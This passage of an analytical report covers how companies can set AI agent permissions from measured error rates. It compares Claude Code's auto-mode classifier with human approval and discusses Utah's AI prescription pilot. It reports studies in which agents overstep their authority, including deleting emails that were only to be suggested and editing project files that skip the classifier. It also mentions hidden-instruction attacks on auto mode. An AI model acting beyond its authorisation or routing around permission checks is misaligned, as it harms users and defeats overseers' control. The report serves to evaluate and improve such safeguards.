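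A company that has seen few wrong deletions can't tell whether one omission in 5 or one in 50 does harm. An agent can also follow every rule and still delete the wrong record. Severity scores don't solve this. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so one severe violation counts as much as four minor ones. But the company estimates that a wrong deletion costs as much as 1,000 bad replies.

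### Borrowing evidence from similar categories

A hierarchical model estimates many categories' error rates together. In the simple version described in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), each category has its own rate, and all the rates come from a shared beta distribution. This approach, called partial pooling, puts each category's estimate between its own observed error rate and the group's average. The fewer cases a category has, the closer its estimate is to the average.

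Suppose the agent already handles many kinds of deletion, and the model finds that their error rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, which has a mean of 0.1%. For a new kind of deletion with *k* errors in *n* trials, the estimated error rate is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1,000)

After 100 clean trials in a category, the upper bound on its error rate is 2.95% from those trials alone. Evidence from the other categories, equivalent to another 999 clean trials, lowers the bound to 0.27%, which is still above 0.05%.

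But suppose the agent is bad at the new kind and gets 3 of the 100 wrong. The model estimates an error rate of 0.36% instead of 3%. Pooling can therefore hide a dangerous category, especially one with few cases, which is where a company most wants to use pooling.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical models even for tests with fewer than 20 cases per group. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* measured how much extra reasoning helped agents. Its hierarchical estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of cases. That is good evidence for using these models to describe overall performance, but it doesn't show that they detect the one category that differs from the rest. A company should therefore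 pool only categories that it has good reason to think are alike, and should never pool replies with deletions.

### Testing many categories at once

Each 95% test has up to a 5% chance of passing an agent whose error rate is at or above the limit. If the company tests 20 categories and the agent's error rate is exactly at the limit in every one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 100 categories, Taneja and Weber calculate a chance of 99.4%, and about five would pass.

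The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the categories. With 20 categories, each test may have only a 0.25% chance of passing an agent whose true error rate is at the limit. That roughly doubles the number of error-free trials required, to 237 for refunds and 11,980 for deletions.

The stricter test isn't always worth the extra trials. An agent exactly at the break-even error rate costs the company the same with or without review, so passing it by mistake does no harm on average. Agents with error rates far above the limit rarely pass even without the stricter test. For example, the company's current agent, which gets 5% of refunds wrong, has about a 0.2% chance of getting 119 in a row right. The stricter test makes more sense for irreversible actions, where the company may have underestimated the cost of an error.

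Repeated attempts at one category cause a similar problem. In Taneja and Weber's product, a rejected action resets the count of clean approvals to zero, and the agent can try again. They calculate that an agent with a 2% error rate needs 965 actions on average to get the 149 consecutive approvals that a 2% limit requires. An agent with twice that error rate will also pass eventually, after about 10,900 actions on average. The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt, so a company should restrict how often an unchanged agent may retake the test.

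### Confidence thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

Within a category, a company can let the agent act alone on only those tasks where its confidence is above a threshold. Chow's rule gives the best threshold if the confidence is accurate, but agents are often overconfident. Learn then Test and conformal risk control choose the threshold from test results. Their guarantees hold even if the agent's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, but the agent will then have to hand over more tasks.

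Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced Learn then Test in 2022. One version works as follows:

1. Collect tasks with known right answers that played no part in building the agent.
2. List possible confidence thresholds from strictest to loosest.
3. For each threshold in turn, test whether the data rule out an error rate above the limit, at 95% confidence.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

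If testing stops at the first failure, the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit is at most 5%, however long the list is.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and other colleagues published in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee but allows looser thresholds. It requires that loosening the threshold can never reduce the number of errors. The company chooses the loosest threshold for which

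(errors in the test + 1) ÷ (test cases + 1) ≤ limit

Suppose the company has 900 past refunds and wants the agent to wrongly pay, without review, no more than 2.5% of all refunds. Conformal risk control lets it loosen the threshold until the agent would have wrongly paid 21 of the 900. Learn then Test, with an exact binomial test, allows only 14. It is stricter because it gives 95% confidence that the threshold actually chosen keeps the error rate within the limit. Conformal risk control keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over all the test sets the company might have drawn, so a threshold chosen from one particular set may produce a higher rate.

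Both methods assume that future tasks come from the same source as the test cases, so the guarantees can fail when conditions change. The guarantees also apply to the category as a whole, so a threshold that meets the limit for all refunds could still fail for foreign-currency ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for every topic or subgroup is generally impossible with limited data.

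A threshold can't rescue an agent cheaply if its error rate is far above the limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of tasks that such an agent must hand over:

(error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

For the company's refunds, this is 2.6%, or about 23 a month, but only if the agent is less confident about every wrong refund than about any right one. With realistic confidence scores, it has to hand over many more.

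Kotte tested six open language models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting data from text, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. At strict limits, Kotte could certify a threshold for only 51 to 80 of the combinations, depending on the statistical test. The models' error rates were often far above the limit, including about 80% on one set of questions. Stronger models would do better, but the choice of test would still matter. With the loosest bound Kotte used, it would take nearly 3,000 error-free refunds to establish a 2.5% limit, compared with 119 for the exact binomial test.

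Kotte's most successful test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets a fraction of it on each task being done correctly, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly at the limit. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the rate is below it. A company could use a test of this kind to check the results after every refund without raising that chance above 5%. With Kotte's cap on the size of bets, it would need more than 240 refunds without an error instead of 119.

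Other researchers have extended these methods to new kinds of model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) controls the risk of models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and its guarantee holds however often someone looks at the results. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies conformal risk control to reasoning models that work within a fixed budget.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples an agent's answers repeatedly and reports how reliable the most frequent answer is. That figure is an estimate rather than a guarantee. For users who need 95% confidence, the paper adds a Clopper–Pearson bound, which a company should use when setting permissions.

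### Why repeated runs are not separate trials

Running an agent five times on the same task is easier than finding five different tasks, but it gives less evidence about the category. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks. If an agent had succeeded on all 130 customer service runs, a company that treated the runs as independent would calculate an upper bound of 2.3% on its error rate and let it pay refunds. But the runs cover only 26 different tasks, so the bound could be as high as 10.9%.

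Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency. If *s* is the share of runs on a task that succeed, Rabanser and colleagues score the task's outcome consistency as

(2*s* − 1)²

and average the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. In *New Paper*, a summary of their first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for 14 models. They later corrected a mistake in the calculation, so that range is only a rough guide. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

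Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety:

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions across repeated runs | Similar types of action, but in varying order |
| Time and computing cost across runs | Highly variable, especially on general assistant tasks |
| Success despite tool failures and changed data formats | High for most models |
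| Success after rewording the instructions | Varied widely between models |
| Match between average confidence and success rate | Better in recent models |
| Higher confidence on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail | Better on customer service, but not on general assistant tasks |
| Rule violations | Less frequent in recent models |

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, already have successors that may do better. The overall score also averages metrics that matter more to some users than to others. For example, a company that sets permissions may not care whether its agent takes steps in the same order every time.

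Outcome consistency matters more. If an agent always fails on gift card refunds, the company can send those to a clerk, but if it fails on a random 5% of refunds, the company can't tell in advance which ones to send.

Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes unattended work needs an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Establishing the lower rate would take about 3,000 trials without an error, and the higher rate about 300,000, so an agent might be accurate enough without anyone being able to show it.

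### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task, so 95% success per step gave only 36% success over 20 independent steps. To keep the error rate of a 20-step refund under 2.5%, each step must fail no more than 0.13% of the time. Establishing that rate for a single step would take 2,367 trials without a failure.

It is much easier to test 119 whole refunds. The company could also test each of the 20 steps 119 times, starting each trial from a prepared state. If the steps are independent and all 2,380 trials are clean, the evidence is as strong as 119 clean refunds, but only if the agent does as well in real work as it does from the prepared states. An agent given a correct order file at step 12 may do better than one relying on its own notes from steps 1 to 11.

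To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state just before each one. It is reassuring if the agent fails every trial. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the meaning of such a record depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

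Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If every failure in real use sends it back to the start, evaluators can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

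### Errors in the labels

Each trial needs a label that records whether the agent was right, and some labels are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original customer service tasks because an earlier check had found flaws in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Models were considerably more accurate on the 26 tasks than on the full set. Their confidence also matched their results better, since some confident right answers on the flawed tasks had been marked wrong.

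Even a few wrong labels can spoil a test with a very low error limit. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of correct deletions as errors, a perfect agent will appear to make about 60 errors in 5,990 deletions. A person can easily re-examine those 60, but errors that the grader overlooks are harder to find. If the company uses a clerk's decisions as labels and the clerk catches 80% of wrong refunds, an agent that gets 2.5% wrong will appear to get 2% wrong. The company then needs 149 clean approvals instead of 119. If the clerk never recognises one type of error, testing more approvals will not reveal it.

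AI graders make it affordable to label thousands of cases, but they add their own errors. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge rule violations and list this among their study's limitations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against the common practice of treating an AI grader's raw scores as the truth. The software it describes can correct them with a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of cases that people have also labelled. In its basic form,

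corrected error rate = AI grader's rate on all cases + (people's rate − AI grader's rate, on the cases both labelled)

Suppose an AI grader finds errors in 3% of 5,000 refunds. People also check 500 of these refunds and find errors in 4% of them, while the grader finds errors in 3% of the same 500. The corrected rate is 4%, and most of its uncertainty comes from the 500-refund sample. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a similar idea, a statistical framework that assesses the grader while answering the evaluation's original question.

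This works less well for deletions. At an error rate of 0.05%, there is a 78% chance that 500 deletions include no wrong ones, so the company would probably learn nothing from people's labels about what the grader misses. It can instead plant wrong deletions among the cases. If it plants 59 and the grader catches them all, the company can be 95% confident that the grader misses no more than 5% of errors like those. The agent's real errors may be harder to catch, particularly if the grader runs on the same model as the agent and shares its blind spots.

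## Permission checks in coding agents compared with human approval

Coding agents provide unusually detailed public measurements of an automatic checker that replaces a person. These agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, where one bad command can delete files or break a live service. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks commands instead. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August and is now the default on all plans, according to Anthropic's documentation.

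In this section, the signal is a command that is harmful or that the user has not authorised, so a miss means letting such a command run.

### The three tiers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed | They run without a check |
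| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | They run without a check |
| 3 | Everything else, such as system commands, web requests and changes outside the project | The classifier decides |

These tiers are based on potential harm, not task error rates. Reading a file changes nothing, and developers can usually undo a bad edit through version control. Auto mode doesn't adjust permissions according to the agent's record, so an agent that got half of its edits wrong could still edit freely, and the classifier would still check the next deployment by an agent that had completed 1,000 without a mistake.

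The classifier also has prohibitions, which Anthropic's configuration guide divides into hard and soft rules. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data to outsiders, whatever the user says. Soft rules cover actions such as deploying to a live service or force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. A user can override a soft rule by naming the exact action, as in "force-push this branch". A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push.

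Organisations can add their own rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier sees a command. A deny rule always blocks a matching command, and an ask rule always sends it to a person. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is less reliable, because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop that message.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier's decision and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it, but it also leaves out useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the classifier may be unable to determine whether that job belongs to the user.

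### Error rates in March 2026

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reviews each blocked action, reasoning before it decides, and allows those that seem harmless.

| | False alarms (10,000 real commands) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
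| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by using a password it happened to find.

Stage two releases about 95% of the harmless commands that stage one stopped, along with 11% of the overeager ones. In signal detection terms, it raises discrimination (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the threshold (c) from −0.1 to 0.9, so the full pipeline is better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones but blocks less readily. These values are rough because the false alarms and the misses come from different sets of commands.

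The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-alarm rate. It is based on 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is also selective, because Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier might do worse on those.

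Fifty-two cases are also too few to set permissions by category. Anthropic's default prohibitions fall into four groups, including destroying data and weakening security. If the 52 actions were spread evenly, each group would have 13. Even if the classifier caught all 13 in a group, its true miss rate there could be as high as 21%. Miss rates may differ widely between categories, since the classifier missed a smaller share of data leaks, although those leaks were synthetic.

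If one command in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 10,000 commands the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be justified. This is tolerable because the agent is told when a command is blocked and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless commands to produce 20 needless blocks.

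In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

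In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement on no checks but arguably a step back from careful manual approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested how careful manual approval is.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

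The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were caught only by the classifier and 6 only by the testers, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People did especially badly on the commands the classifier missed. They caught 15% of those it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to detect. Having a person review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

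Letting people override the classifier's blocks could be far worse. If they had approved the same commands as before, the classifier and the people together would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053, or 13%. A warning from the classifier would probably make people more careful, but the experiment did not test that.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits Landy's and Hawley's warnings about how people handle rare signals, since each tester saw only one dangerous command, often among dozens of routine ones.

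### What the experiment leaves out

Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the detection rates alone cannot show which checker is more skilled.

False alarms are unlikely to reverse the result. If the classifier had kept its March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, its d′ in this experiment would be 3.9. Even if the testers had rejected only one harmless command in 10,000, their d′ would be just 2.6. Real users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission requests. If the testers had rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be 0.8, and late in a session they would have rejected dangerous commands (5%) only slightly more often than harmless ones (3%).

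The decline over a session might mean that the testers became worse at recognising dangerous commands, or that they became less willing to reject anything. In the first case, better explanations of each command might help. In the second, reminding people of the harm a mistake could do might be enough. Telling these apart would require the testers' false-alarm rates early and late in the session, which are missing.

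The report also gives no results by category, so a company can't learn from it whether people are better at spotting a bad deletion than a data leak, or whether the classifier's misses were concentrated in one kind of command. It doesn't state how many different commands the researchers planted, either. If they reused a small set, the 89% would be much weaker evidence about new commands.

The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes the human result more worrying but means the classifier's 89% may not hold for subtler harms. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that even on these commands, auto mode let 11% through.

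### Approval rates

Users approved 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful.

By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule letting some system commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For many users, the practical alternative to auto mode was therefore little or no checking.

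Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans more closely than individual commands. A company that wants human judgement may get more of it by asking for approval once, before the work starts, than by asking 50 times along the way.

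An organisation that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of errors when they catch only 13.6% will set its break-even error rate at about a sixth of the correct value. The correct limit is higher, but that would not be evidence of safety.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and the users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

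The comparison has a selection problem, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose equal numbers of people use each mode and 63 sessions in each involve serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful. That could happen if the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more readily, for example because a blocked command looks suspicious.

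Users also choose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may involve more work on live databases, where serious harm is easier to cause. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions.

Blocks are also weak evidence of prevented harm. Anthropic cites one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as a sign that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that made mostly unnecessary blocks could produce the same figure. The company's individual examples are more convincing. In one, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to grant full control of the account.

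### When the user's request is ambiguous

A command can be safe in itself and still go beyond what the user authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's goal was clear but the limits were not. The tasks were deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program), cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

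Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying counts. Together with the rates in the original paper, they give this breakdown:

| | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Project file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
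| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Nearly half of the misses never reached the classifier. When the command-line tool it expected was missing, the agent often changed the same records by editing files in the project folder. Auto mode treats such edits as low-risk, whatever their effect, because developers can undo them. That is reasonable for source code but not for a file that controls which jobs are running.

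The classifier did no better than chance on the actions it checked. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its d′ was about zero. It seems to have responded mostly to how dangerous an action looked. It blocked more authorised actions in high-risk environments, and the overall miss rate was lower for sweeping requests than for requests about a single object.

Ji and colleagues point out that these results do not contradict the 17% miss rate from March, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But the results do show that a checker's miss rate on one kind of case can be a poor predictor of its miss rate on another.

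A later study suggests that much of the problem comes from the requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on OpenAI's Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code, each of which has its own automatic checker.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
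| Unauthorised actions the agent proposed | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Share of those the checker let through | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Authorised actions the checker blocked | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Tasks that ended with unauthorised changes | 13 of 128 | 54 of 128 | 24 of 128 |

Claude Code caused less damage than Codex because its agent proposed fewer unauthorised actions and its checker let through a smaller share of them. A reader could not tell from the last row alone whether to improve the agent or the checker.

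Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain tickets. The test's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit. A careful person with the same information might well have approved the deletion too.

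Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. False alarms fell to 3% or less in all three. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and the study did not test how well partial instructions work.

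Replacing the Codex and Qwen Code checkers with stronger models from the same companies did not reduce their misses. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 out of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Its false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134, so measuring only misses would have made the change look like a large improvement.

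Small tests of a checker can also mislead because its decisions on the same actions vary between runs. Claude Code's usual checker judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Once the limits were clear, showing the checker the output of the agent's tools also helped. In a common test procedure with several models, the miss rate on job cancellations fell from 60% to 4% because the output showed whose job it was. Hiding that output protects Claude Code's classifier from hostile text but makes it worse at this kind of task. A company could reasonably decide this separately for each category, for example by showing the checker output from its own job scheduler but not from web pages.

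### How often agents exceed their authority

The size of the problem also depends on how often agents attempt things they shouldn't. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with no checker in place. In one of its examples, a user asks which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some of them while preparing the list. The user had asked only for suggestions, so the deletion was unauthorized even if the emails were worthless.

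The researchers collected 44 real cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, healthcare and travel. They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

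The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs where it completed its task. A company that measured only task completion would have counted all of those runs as successes. The error rate used to set permissions for a task category therefore has to include unauthorised actions as well as failures to complete the task.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may have asked more questions in runs where they were already more cautious. In 68% of the overstepping runs where the agent contacted the user, it did so only after its first unauthorised action.

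Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. In 24% of cases, the agent overstepped at least once in three runs. If the agent had been equally likely to overstep on every run, at about the overall rate, the figure would have been nearly 47%. The errors therefore seem concentrated in particular tasks, which is encouraging for setting permissions by category. But they report no rate for each of the study's ten areas, and with 24 to 38 tasks in each, such rates would be rough anyway.

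In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), coding agents given vague instructions for managing software systems crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Agents did much worse when the instruction left the target unclear, and signs that an action could have wide effects did very little to stop them.

The researchers picked situations where agents were likely to overstep, so none of these percentages is the base rate in ordinary work. A company that used 19.2% as its base rate would greatly overestimate how many of its checker's blocks were justified.

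### Deliberate attacks

All the tests of ambiguous requests involved honest mistakes. An attacker can also try to mislead an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the evaluation repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could still be about 4%.

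The result also provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes one that a security researcher published later in August. It succeeded in most of the few attempts made. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists attack. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, a protection that works even when the checker fails.

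### Which commands a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands in an experiment. The advice could be right, because the testers faced a stream of routine requests, while an engineer might review only three changes a day to a system they know well. But the testers missed about 83% even at the start of a session, so reducing the number of requests may not be enough.

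Some teams already combine the methods. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who runs several sessions in auto mode but approves actions personally when the agent reviews colleagues' code. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. Such rules need testing too. An ask rule, for example, matches the text of a command, so it can miss the same action written differently.

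The break-even rule roughly estimates when adding a human reviewer is worthwhile. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier misses 17% of those, and each review costs $2. If the reviewer catches only 5% of what the classifier missed, as in the August experiment, reviewing every command the classifier allows pays off only when a harmful command costs more than about $235,000 on average. If the reviewer catches half, the threshold falls to about $23,500. A company could measure its own engineers' catch rate in each category by planting harmful commands among those they review. It could also count the harmless commands they reject.

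## Where AI already acts alone in some classes of medical and moderation work

Anthropic decided for itself which commands its coding agent may run without human approval. In medicine, a company usually needs a regulator's permission before its AI can act alone, and the permission covers a narrow class of cases. In 2026, Utah began testing whether an AI performs well enough to be allowed to handle routine prescriptions alone.

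### How an AI renews a prescription in Utah

Utah's AI office can relax a state rule for one company's product for a limited time, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, covers prescription renewals. State and federal law do not normally let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

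The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system searches Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. If it finds one, the case goes to a physician.
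3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

The AI may renew only drugs on an agreed list. It may not renew a controlled substance, start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any point.

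Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients in total, though some early press reports described it as 250 renewals in each drug class. Doctronic plans to check only 10% of cases in the second stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would break the agreement unless the state has amended it in writing.

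Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, so physicians were still approving every renewal.

### What 250 clean cases would show

If physicians found no errors in 250 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the AI's error rate would be about 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without an error, it would be 0.24%.

Whether a 1.2% error rate is low enough depends on the drug. If a physician's review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, then under the break-even rule an AI with that error rate should act alone only when a wrong renewal costs less than about $1,000 on average. Among the drugs on the list, that may be true of vitamin D, but it is less likely for apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding.

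The agreement's drug list sorts drugs into classes, such as cardiovascular, mental health and anti-coagulation, but the review stages don't use these classes. If only 5 of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and the AI made no errors on those five, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. The rule in the press reports would have been much better for measuring error rates by class, because 250 cases without an error in each class would put an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for every class, though it would take much longer for the rarer drugs.

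The pilot's drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, although Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory monitoring. The AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate tests.

Repeat customers weaken the evidence further. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a patient renewing three drugs forgets to mention a kidney problem, all three renewals may be wrong for the same reason. The agreement counts patients instead of renewals, which avoids treating those renewals as three independent tests.

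### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which then went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. Reviewers thought 31% of the cases the AI referred did not need a physician.

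These figures are enough to estimate how well the AI detects requests it should not approve by itself. The table shows the results per 100 requests, taking the physicians' judgement as correct.

| Who decides whether a renewal was appropriate | Risky requests passed on | Risky requests recommended for renewal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 19.3 | 6.5 | 75% | 12% |
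| Either physician | 19.3 | 2.2 | 90% | 11% |

The AI therefore missed either a quarter or a tenth of the risky requests, depending on who settles the disagreements. A quarter is probably too high, because a physician who asks for more information has not found the renewal unsafe. But a tenth is probably too low. Second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, even though they might have objected to some of the other 91% if they had seen them.

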